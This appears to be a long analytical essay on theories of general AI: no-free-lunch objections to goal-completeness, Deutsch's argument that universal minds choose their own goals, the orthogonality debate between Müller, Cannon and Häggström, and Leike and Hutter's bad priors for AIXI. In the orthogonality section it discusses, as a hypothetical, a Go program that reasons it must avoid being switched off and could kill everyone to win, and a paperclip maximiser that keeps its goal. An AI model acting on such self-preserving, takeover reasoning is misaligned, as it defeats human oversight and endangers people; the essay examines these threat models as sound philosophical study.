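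### The no-free-lunch objection

A commenter on Shapira's post objected that goal-completeness makes little sense as a rigorous concept because of the no-free-lunch theorems. The commenter wrote that, averaged across all goals, "my stupid random action generator is equally as bad as the superintelligence".

The theorem concerns search algorithms. In the setting described by Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, an unknown function f gives a value to each candidate in a finite set. A search algorithm picks a candidate, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned so far to pick another that it hasn't tried. For any two such algorithms, any number of steps and any way of scoring the values they find, each score occurs as often for one algorithm as for the other across all possible functions f.

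Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. If every function is equally likely, someone might as well have rolled a die for each candidate's value. Learning that one candidate has the value 9 then doesn't help predict the next candidate's value.

The theorem is easy to check in a small case. Suppose the warehouse robot has two plans. Turning left takes the box to room 12, and turning right takes it to room 14. A goal is defined by which of these two outcomes count as success, so there are four possible goals.

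| What counts as success | Always turn left | Always turn right | Read the goal, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Room 12 only | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Room 14 only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Either room | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Goals achieved | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each plan succeeds for two of the four goals, and a robot that tosses a coin also averages two, so the commenter is right about these cases. But a robot that reads the goal and knows where each turn leads achieves three, failing only at the goal that no plan can achieve. With ten plans that lead to ten different rooms, there are 1,024 goals. Any fixed plan achieves 512 of them, while the robot that reads the goal achieves 1,023.

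The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to "black-box" search. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that a black-box algorithm has access only to the values of the candidates it has tried, not to the inner workings of the function. Shapira's AI, however, receives the goal as its input. The objection therefore fails as stated, even when the average covers every goal.

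The commenter later proposed a different class of goals, each specifying the position of every atom in the universe. Suppose there are a million possible arrangements and the robot can bring about a hundred of them. It succeeds for 100 of the million goals if it reads the goal, and for one on average if it picks a plan at random. Reading the goal makes success a hundred times more likely, but the robot nearly always fails either way, so an average over goals like these is a very poor measure of how useful an agent is.

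### Structure in the world and in the goals

The robot that reads its goal has an advantage only because it knows where its plans lead. If any plan were equally likely to lead to any room, and the robot had no map, reading the goal wouldn't help it choose its first plan. It couldn't learn a map from experience either, because it couldn't use the results of past plans to predict where untried ones lead.

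The usual reply is that the real world isn't like this. Yudkowsky gives it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet, an AI researcher, had cited the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with rules for predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no knowledge of the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads the probability

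(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about 0.67. For a coin with a bias of 0.73, it does nearly as well as the fixed rule after about 200 tosses. It also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, for which the fixed rule predicts badly.

People are more general predictors than Laplace's rule. After seeing heads, tails, tails repeated many times, people expect heads next, but Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of only about one third. None of these methods can beat chance on average over all possible sequences, but some work in far more of the environments that actually occur. Yudkowsky concludes that predictors can be more or less general relative to an orderly universe like ours.

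In the comments on Shapira's post, the critic answered that the average is over goals, not worlds, and that physics doesn't restrict which goals someone might have. This is correct, but it matters less than it seems, because an agent in an orderly world can learn where its actions lead. It can then serve even a strange goal, provided that someone can state the goal in a form short enough to read. For an arbitrary goal over a huge number of outcomes, the shortest statement may be a full list of the outcomes that satisfy it.

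The goals people set are far from arbitrary, and a sharper version of the theorem shows why this matters. Igel and Toussaint report that all black-box algorithms tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the candidates gives another function in the set. The four goals in the table form a closed set, since swapping the two rooms leaves the list unchanged. Without "room 14 only", the set is no longer closed and the tie disappears. Turning left then succeeds for two of the three remaining goals and turning right for one.

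Few sets are closed in this way. With four candidates and two values, there are 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, and only 31 of them are closed. This count is weak evidence that sets of real problems aren't closed because, as McDermott notes of similar arguments, nobody draws real problems at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint give a better reason, which is that neighbouring candidates have similar values in many real problems. For example, moving a box by a centimetre rarely turns a perfect delivery into a worthless one. Shuffling the values would destroy this pattern, so the set of such problems isn't closed.

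Structure makes it possible for one algorithm to outperform another, but it doesn't show which one will. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, stresses that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it is applied to. Suppose one algorithm searches for low values by always moving downhill, and another by moving uphill. Over all functions, each outperforms the other equally often. Knowing only that real problems are not uniformly distributed gives no reason to favour the downhill one; that takes an argument that real problems suit it. Similarly, the orderliness of the world removes an obstacle to Shapira's engine but doesn't show that any particular engine will work.

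### What "effectively" means

The critic then considered an agent that takes random actions until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. This agent will eventually succeed whatever the goal is, so the critic asked whether it counts as goal-complete. The critic was arguing that the interesting part of the definition is the word "effectively", rather than the range of goals.

Even the claim that the agent will "eventually" succeed assumes that it can never get permanently stuck. If the robot can fall down a stairwell, random movements may disable it before it finds room 12. Even without that risk, the search can take too long. Suppose a delivery takes thirty left-or-right turns and only one sequence works. There are about a billion possible sequences, and by Igel and Toussaint's formula for search without repetition, finding the right one takes roughly half a billion attempts on average.

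Shapira agreed that an agent this slow is a degenerate case. He replied that one could quibble about Turing-completeness in the same way, by asking whether a simple machine that lists every possible output counts as universal. He still considers the concept useful because capable general agents, such as humans, form a cluster clearly distinct from other animals and narrow AI.

The comparison with Turing machines doesn't hold. A universal machine must give the same output as the program it is supplied with, and must stop when that program stops. Turing's definition therefore excludes a machine that lists every output. Speed is irrelevant to the definition because the output is either right or wrong, so even a very slow machine can be universal. The definition of goal-completeness excludes the random agent only by the word "effectively", and Shapira doesn't say how effective an agent has to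 be. Another commenter made a similar point, that optimisation has no single correct output.

In the comments, Shapira describes humans as goal-complete because many people can produce plans that score much better than random on a very broad range of goals. This reasonably describes a cluster, but "much better", "many" and "very broad" are matters of degree. An AI could meet a modest version of the definition while failing at most of the goals that would make it useful or dangerous.

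### One engine or many specialists

A computer engineer in the same discussion challenged the forecast. The engineer argued that general chips replaced dedicated circuits because logic gates are so cheap and reliable that the extra computation does no harm, whereas AI is much less reliable. When a system that reasons freely over time makes a mistake, the cause is hard to find because the system's internal state is too large and opaque. Engineers would therefore compress a general model into a narrow one, restrict its inputs and stop it from learning further before letting it control anything important. They would also add independent safeguards, such as the fuse in a water heater that cuts the power if the chip fails to.

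Shapira answered that the fuse would be worth having even with a simpler circuit. In his view, the move to general chips barely reduced reliability and often improved it, since software is easier to get right than a complex circuit and can monitor itself. He expected a goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as a narrow one. But he accepted that the analogy would fail if some component specific to goal-complete AI were unreliable, and that specialised hardware would still be used in some areas, as in Bitcoin mining.

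His answer is convincing for chips, which consist of the same kinds of gates as the circuits they replaced, but there is no such guarantee for AI. A system that accepts any goal has to interpret the goal and make a plan, and it can fail at either step, whereas a controller built only to keep water at 50 degrees does neither. The engineer has not shown that these extra steps must make an AI less reliable overall, since a narrow system may fail when something unexpected happens. Tests of actual products could settle which is more reliable, a question Turing's theorem does not address.

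Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), make the opposite forecast in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which includes a reply to Hassabis. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They favour systems that quickly learn important new tasks, and they expect an AI that specialises in folding proteins to outperform one that also has to fold laundry.

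They rest part of this case on the no-free-lunch theorem, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Neither argument counts against an engine that works on one goal at a time. A general chip doesn't divide its transistors among all the programs it might run. The theorem also doesn't favour algorithms that specialise in one field. McDermott points out that a single generic algorithm could beat random search on every problem people care about, as long as it does worse on problems they don't care about.

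Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence from machine learning. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures because of training and design choices specific to that task. Such results suggest that generality can reduce performance, by an amount that may or may not be small enough for one engine to win most of the market.

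### What a precise version would need

Before anyone could prove or test that an agent is goal-complete, a definition would have to state which goals it covers, how well the agent must do at them, and how much time, memory and data the agent may use. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the first two.

They consider an agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. A simple goal is to reach certain states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, such as "collect the box, then reach room 12", or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent qualifies, for a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ, if for every goal of depth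 n or less

chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance that any agent could have.

If the best possible robot would deliver a box 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, a qualifying robot must deliver it at least 72% of the time. Impossible goals don't count against the agent because it is compared with the best possible one. Goals with a "next step" condition are also hard for the random agent, which may eventually reach the right state by chance but will seldom make the right move when it is required.

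Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that qualifies for some n above 1 must have learned a model of its environment. Their method is to offer the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where it can't do both. Its choice reveals which it is more likely to achieve, and enough choices reveal the probabilities that govern the environment. If an action leads to some state with probability P, one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

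√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of up to 51 steps, and at most about 0.06 with goals of up to 201 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

This theorem does apply to agents that take goals as input, but its reasoning runs in the opposite direction from Shapira's. It assumes an agent that already meets the standard and derives what that agent must know, which doesn't show that AI developers will build one. The definition also sets no limit on computing time, so a robot that spent a century on each turn could still qualify.

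Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Making a general-purpose chip doesn't require such a model. The chip in a microwave oven can run its timer without any information about food, but a robot that must achieve whatever goal it is given in a warehouse has to learn how the warehouse works.

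## The argument that universal minds choose their own goals

Shapira expects a general AI to work towards whatever goal its user supplies. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, also starts from universality but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a program that creates explanations as people do. He argues that an AGI would be a person, so it would choose its own goals and could refuse anyone else's. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis fails for the minds that worry Bostrom, because nobody could build a general intelligence that keeps trying to make paperclips no matter what it comes to understand.

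### From physics to persons

The Church-Turing thesis covers what a person can calculate by rote. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". The principle is based on the idea that every calculation is a physical process (Quanta Magazine, 2015). A person using an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator obey the same physical laws.

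Classical physics and Turing's universal machine do not satisfy the principle as worded, because classical quantities vary continuously while the machine works in discrete steps. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which is compatible with the principle if the world obeys quantum theory. In an essay quoted by *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he later wrote that universality had been a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it". He proved that one quantum computer can do whatever any other quantum computer can, but extending this to every physical system assumes that quantum theory describes them all correctly. That assumption is a claim about nature rather than a theorem, although there is no good evidence that brains are an exception.

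The rest of the argument comes from an essay by Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), and from his interviews. It has six steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.
2. Brains are physical systems, so some program would do everything a human brain does.
3. People are universal explainers, meaning that with enough time and memory they can create and understand any explanation.
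4. An AGI would be a universal explainer too. It would therefore be a person, and it could not understand anything that humans are inherently unable to understand.
5. Goals are ideas, and a universal explainer can criticise and replace any of its ideas, including its goals.
6. Moral questions have true answers that such a mind can look for, so an AGI that grows up in a decent society has no general tendency to become its enemy.

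Universality supports only the first two steps, which establish that a suitable program exists. Deutsch is clear that this doesn't provide the program. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 dialogue published by Walker, he says that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to program it. In Sana's September 2025 podcast *David Deutsch*, he adds that brains, chess engines and large language models all run on equally universal hardware and differ in their programs. He thinks nobody yet understands the AGI program even in principle.

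### Emulating and understanding

Deutsch argues that humans and AGIs are equal because any universal computer can emulate any other. People can work through the steps of a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so their brains must be universal too. He concludes that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory.

But following the steps of a program takes no insight. Suppose an AGI explains some new phenomenon, and a clerk with unlimited paper and patience works through its entire program by hand. The clerk will reach the same explanation but need not understand it. Step 3 asserts that the clerk could then learn to understand it. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the clerk's ability to do the arithmetic.

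In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch considers the view, which he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that some concepts may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. He replies that if a concept needed special brain hardware, that hardware could only be a kind of computer, and that engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to the brain.

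This reply makes the claim of equality much weaker. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. If adding hardware and software is allowed, people and AGIs could differ as much as apes and people do and still be equal "in principle". To rule this out, Deutsch needs the human program to be universal already, with no additions except speed and memory. He argues that believing parts of reality are permanently inaccessible to us is believing in the supernatural. But a limit on human understanding would break no law of nature, just as a dog's inability to learn calculus breaks none. The success of science is some evidence for step 3, but it gives no information about explanations that nobody has managed to think of.

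### Speed, memory and differences between people

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". A commenter quotes this passage below the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022). Häggström replies that by the same reasoning he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since he is a universal explainer too. The commenter correctly objects that Deutsch never said universal explainers can't be defeated. Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But Häggström's example still refutes the claim of equality "in every important sense", because losing a war is important even to someone who could have understood the winner's strategy with enough time.

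Speed alone could make a large difference. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. Deutsch replies that some work can't be hurried, such as collecting three years of satellite data. He also argues that people can use faster hardware too, so he sees no lasting advantage for AGIs.

The first reply is correct, but it doesn't apply to mathematics, as Deutsch accepts, or to programming or planning. The second depends on how well people can connect themselves to the hardware. An AGI could move entirely to a faster computer, whereas a person can only hand over parts of a task and must still read the results at human speed. Deutsch estimates that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, which is useful but far less than a thousandfold speedup.

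He also doubts that an AGI would make many copies of itself, because it would have to share its property with them, including the computer they run on. That would deter an agent that cares about its possessions, but one that cares about some outcome in the world might welcome many copies that want the same thing. His reply therefore assumes that AGIs have roughly human wants.

People also differ greatly in what they can actually explain. Patel cites an American literacy survey in which 21–24% of adults were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that a difference affecting so many people must be in their software, meaning their ideas, interests and culture, and that they could learn if their circumstances changed enough. He gives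 the example of relatives who were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel finds it odd that people would choose exactly the low test scores and badly paid jobs that lower ability would predict. He adds that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replies that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain this. Neither side can settle the matter with such data, because a twin correlation reflects the causes of differences within a group and doesn't show a limit on what anyone could learn. But Deutsch's answer makes step 3 very hard to test, because whenever someone fails to understand an explanation, he can say they lacked the background or motivation. A gap that persists through a lifetime of schooling matters for predicting what AGIs could do to people, whether its cause is hardware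 or software.

### Can a creative mind keep a fixed goal?

In step 5, Deutsch contradicts the orthogonality thesis. He observes that programmers improved chess engines by increasingly restricting their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. He argues that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. He writes that its objectives are "ideas like any others", which it modifies as it learns. In his view, a program that couldn't do this would lack the generality required of an AGI.

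Pinker challenged this claim. Following the philosopher David Hume, he holds that a system's goals are separate from how well it reasons, so a powerful computer needn't mind serving us. Deutsch replied that a creative system cannot be obedient, because nobody can foresee what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, no one trying to generate more electricity would have thought of the uranium atom. A machine built then and prevented from thinking about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

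Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would also need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that it would need values it could change in order to choose well. This doesn't answer Pinker's question, because steam and solar energy are means of producing electricity, and a machine can switch between them while keeping the same goal. It can also think about uranium without changing that goal.

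Deutsch gives a better example in the Sana interview. He says a gardener has no fixed idea of what a garden is, and works out what it should be while working on it. Many human projects are like this, and a system that had to stick to its first description of the goal would do them badly. But this shows only that a general mind must be able to revise some goals, since it could revise its plans for the garden without ever questioning whether to please its owner.

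AIXI is a partial counterexample, since it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure and never revises its reward. Deutsch could object that AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis and so never has to invent one, whereas any mind that could exist must create its ideas. He would then need to show that inventing ideas requires freedom to change one's final goal. For evidence he turns to prehistoric societies, which he thinks punished novelty so effectively that hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that forcing creativity into a single channel impairs it. But on his account those societies suppressed new methods as well as new aims, so an AI with one fixed aim and complete freedom over methods would be a different case.

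A mind that can revise its goals also won't necessarily do so. Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, just as some people are, and he compares making an AGI to raising a child. If upbringing matters, a universal explainer's eventual goals depend on where it starts. That fits the orthogonality thesis better than it fits the idea that understanding leads everyone to the same values.

Step 6 is meant to fill this gap. In a 2020 post reproduced in the newsletter *Highlights and commentary on David Deutsch's …*, Deutsch argues that when people wonder whether slavery is moral, they are thinking about something objective. A reader asked how an impartial alien would discover that slavery is wrong. One suggestion was to begin by asking which arrangements best help people create knowledge, but this works only for an alien that already cares about creating knowledge. A follower of Deutsch states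 the premise more boldly in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that a mind that surpasses us intellectually "should surpass us morally if its reasoning is genuine", but no universality theorem bears on whether this is true.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reach a similar conclusion without relying on computation. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

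Müller and Cannon think both premises of the argument for existential risk from AI are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. The first premise, that a superintelligent AI could escape human control, needs general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The second, the orthogonality thesis, needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If both premises use general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If both use instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would be so dangerous, because a superhuman chess program has no information about anything beyond the board.

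Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to those who warn of existential risk, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it could not come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary because they see no reason why a program that can think beyond the game about its power supply couldn't also think about its goal.

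The comparison with the general has the same weakness as Deutsch's power station example. A general who abandons a battle still wants to win the war, so stepping back to consider a wider problem is compatible with a fixed final goal. The question about the Go program is harder, and Häggström replies to it directly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence, since every mental ability serves some goal. He distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and coming to believe it, two senses in which the thought may be "accessible". A superintelligent Go player can consider whether promises matter more than winning, but it may not come to believe that they do. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green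 cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins" for the Go player, then it is also false that keeping a promise is better when doing so doesn't change the number of wins.

He also explains why reflection may leave a goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Adopting the new goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the old one. But it would agree to change if, for example, a more powerful AI promised 10^17 paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

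Häggström's mechanism removes the alleged ambiguity, because one can use the broad sense of intelligence in both premises and still hold that some generally intelligent agents would reflect on their goals and keep them. Müller and Cannon point out that people revise their goals, but this shows only that some general intelligences do so, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis's claim that others need not.

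The mechanism assumes, however, that the agent has a definite final goal by which it judges every proposed change. When a colleague asked why the AI couldn't simply recognise a worthier goal, Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that stable final goals are possible. He also doubts whether people have final goals at all. If a trained AI also had no final goal, only many competing aims, his mechanism would not predict what it would do after reflecting.

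He says his case would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Deutsch's step 6 would also need all three to guarantee good behaviour, and even then people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, an AI might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it.

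Häggström also describes a position between the extremes, following a suggestion by Armstrong. In this picture, an agent's goal moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goal could settle almost anywhere, while objective morality of the compelling kind implies that it always settles in the same place. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and the starting goal would determine which one it reaches. Developers would then have less choice over the final goal than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but their choice of starting goal would matter a great deal.

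### A model nobody can obtain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject Deutsch's argument at its second step. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. They are materialists and don't claim that minds involve anything beyond physics.

They make three replies to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. First, it is a conjecture about physics. Second, it implies only that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state, which would mean specifying about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. Third, even a perfect simulation would reproduce just one course of events, without predicting how an open environment will develop.

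The second reply is a good objection only to copying a brain particle by particle. A machine can be intelligent without being a copy of anyone's brain, just as the warehouse robot can drive round a pallet without knowing where the pallet's molecules are. The standard in the third reply is too high. A person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict the world's future, so a simulated person who did equally well would be equally intelligent.

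Landgrebe and Smith also find three restrictions in the universal approximation theorem. The first, which is well known, is that the theorem proves suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on a bounded region, whereas natural environments are open and keep changing, and that it assumes a stable function to approximate, which may not exist for intelligent behaviour.

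These two additions are less serious than they look. The right movement for the robot may change from day to day, but a fixed rule can still select it if the rule takes the robot's whole history as input. The robot's finite lookup table is such a rule.

### Does non-ergodicity make intelligence impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

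(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. A single player who has equally many good and bad rounds gets a typical multiplier of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949,

and loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a stake of $100 has grown to about $13,150 on average, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

This matters for AI because machine learning estimates future errors from past ones. Training minimises the average error on a sample, and the usual guarantees assume that later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their environments are non-ergodic, so the distribution of later data will always differ and good results in training do not guarantee good results afterwards. They conclude that no computer can reproduce general intelligence.

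This doesn't follow, because a method can succeed without a guarantee. Non-ergodicity by itself doesn't prevent learning either. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. Across many such games, half of all tosses are heads, but in any single game the share is close to 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by their definition. Yet Laplace's rule of succession soon predicts the tosses well, because it estimates the chance of heads from the earlier tosses in the same game. Solomonoff's bound doesn't require ergodicity either.

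Landgrebe and Smith say that simple examples like the gamble do not carry over to truly complex systems. They may be right, but then these systems are hard to model because they are complex, and the definition of ergodicity does not show that the difficulty is insurmountable. Their own account of people suggests it is not. They write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they regard the brain as entirely physical. At least one kind of physical system can therefore respond adequately to such processes without a complete mathematical model of its environment. They would need a further argument to show that no program can.

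They come close to conceding this. They accept that simulation may be possible in principle, and say that this is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. That claim concerns what people and their learning algorithms will manage to find. It is weaker than a claim of mathematical impossibility, and it can be tested. They dispute the benchmark results that others cite as progress, but grant that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

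Landgrebe and Smith are closer to Deutsch on the limits of simulability than their conclusions suggest. All three hold that the existence of a program doesn't give anyone the knowledge to write it. Deutsch expects people to acquire that knowledge one day, while Landgrebe and Smith expect that people never will.

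## Does a universal prior guarantee success at a chosen goal?

AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable world, including every computable rule for handing out rewards, so nobody has to write a program for its task. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this doesn't guarantee AIXI will eventually work out how to achieve a given goal, although it does guarantee that its predictions will eventually become accurate.

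### Changing the universal machine

The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice. Each hypothesis gets its weight from the length of its program, and that length depends on which universal machine runs it. For prediction, the choice makes only a limited difference. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Every program for the old machine therefore runs on the new one with c extra bits, so

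M′(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M(x)

for every string x, where M is the old machine's prior and M′ the new one's. If a forecaster who uses M loses at most 100 bits, one who uses M′ loses at most 100 + c, however much data arrives. This follows from the invariance theorem, which states that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a constant.

The same change can reverse an agent's decision. In the earlier example of the robot at a junction, the two environments had programs of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and the robot turned left. On a machine where both programs are 4 bits long, each environment has a weight of 0.5. Turning left is then worth 0.5 and turning right is worth 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, so the robot turns right.

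A forecaster can recover from bad weights because the next bit arrives regardless of the prediction and shows whether it was wrong. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. With experience, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's future reward converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior is for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Suppose the warehouse robot can only turn left or right and will run for 100 cycles. On a specially built universal machine, every program begins with 100 extra bits, one per cycle. If the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the robot's action to the rest of the program; otherwise it passes the action on unchanged.

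All the strings of extra bits have equal weight, so the robot always assigns a probability of one half to a swap. It may learn that the machine swapped its first fifty actions, but this gives no information about whether the machine will swap the fifty-first. Left and right therefore always have the same expected reward, every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Yet the prior is still universal, and it still includes the ordinary warehouse, where left always means left, as a program that starts with 100 zeros.

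This result is fairly easy to discount because the machine has no programs shorter than the robot's lifetime, and the result fails if the robot lives longer while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness, since a forecaster isn't guaranteed to make fewer than 100 errors on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than 100 bits.

### The dogmatic prior

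The second construction is more damaging because it works for agents with no fixed lifetime. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as a robot's policy of circling the charging station and picking up the occasional box left there.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds one extra environment, a trap world. As long as the robot keeps circling, the trap world produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior predicts. If the robot ever does anything else, it gets no reward from then on. For a chosen threshold ε, the new prior gives the trap world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is universal too. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. Rescaling them gives

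weight of the trap world = 1 / (1 + ε), and weight of the ordinary prior = ε / (1 + ε).

With a threshold of 0.1, these weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. A policy's value is its expected future reward on a scale from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (full reward in every cycle). Suppose circling has a value of 0.11.

| | If the trap world is real (0.91) | If the ordinary prior is right (0.09) | Expected value |
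|---|---|---|---|
| Keep circling | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Do anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.09 |

The robot keeps circling, even if delivering boxes to room 12 would earn the full reward of 1 in every cycle. It might stop only if its expected reward from circling fell to 0.1 or less, since it would then have little to lose.

Bayes' rule can't correct this belief, because it changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. While the robot circles, the trap world and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to every observation, so the odds stay at ten to one even after a million cycles. A single rewarded delivery would refute the trap world, but the robot never makes one.

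Leike and Hutter also apply the dogmatic prior to guessing the next bit of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI learns what its own policy will earn, so it can come to predict exactly which of its guesses will be wrong and still make them. It avoids this failure if it maximizes only the next reward, because expected future losses then don't affect its guesses.

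Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version of the proof in which every environment has its own trap-world twin. This shows that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general when their hypotheses include worlds with irreversible mistakes. Leike also finds another problem with AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which runs a program only if it can find a proof that the program never overstates the reward it will earn. He describes a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would behave differently if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine works normally. But by Gödel's theorem, AIXItl cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so on this machine it cannot verify any program and never acts.

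### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, including the policy of a robot that never moves, so Pareto optimality does not guarantee success at a chosen goal.

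Suppose some rival does at least as well as the motionless robot everywhere and better somewhere. At some point the rival must move when the motionless robot would stay still. Some computable world produces the same observations up to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that stays still and nothing to one that moves. The motionless robot does better than the rival in that world, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other policy. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it relies on a class broad enough to include an unfavourable case for every policy, but it doesn't require these cases to be equally likely.

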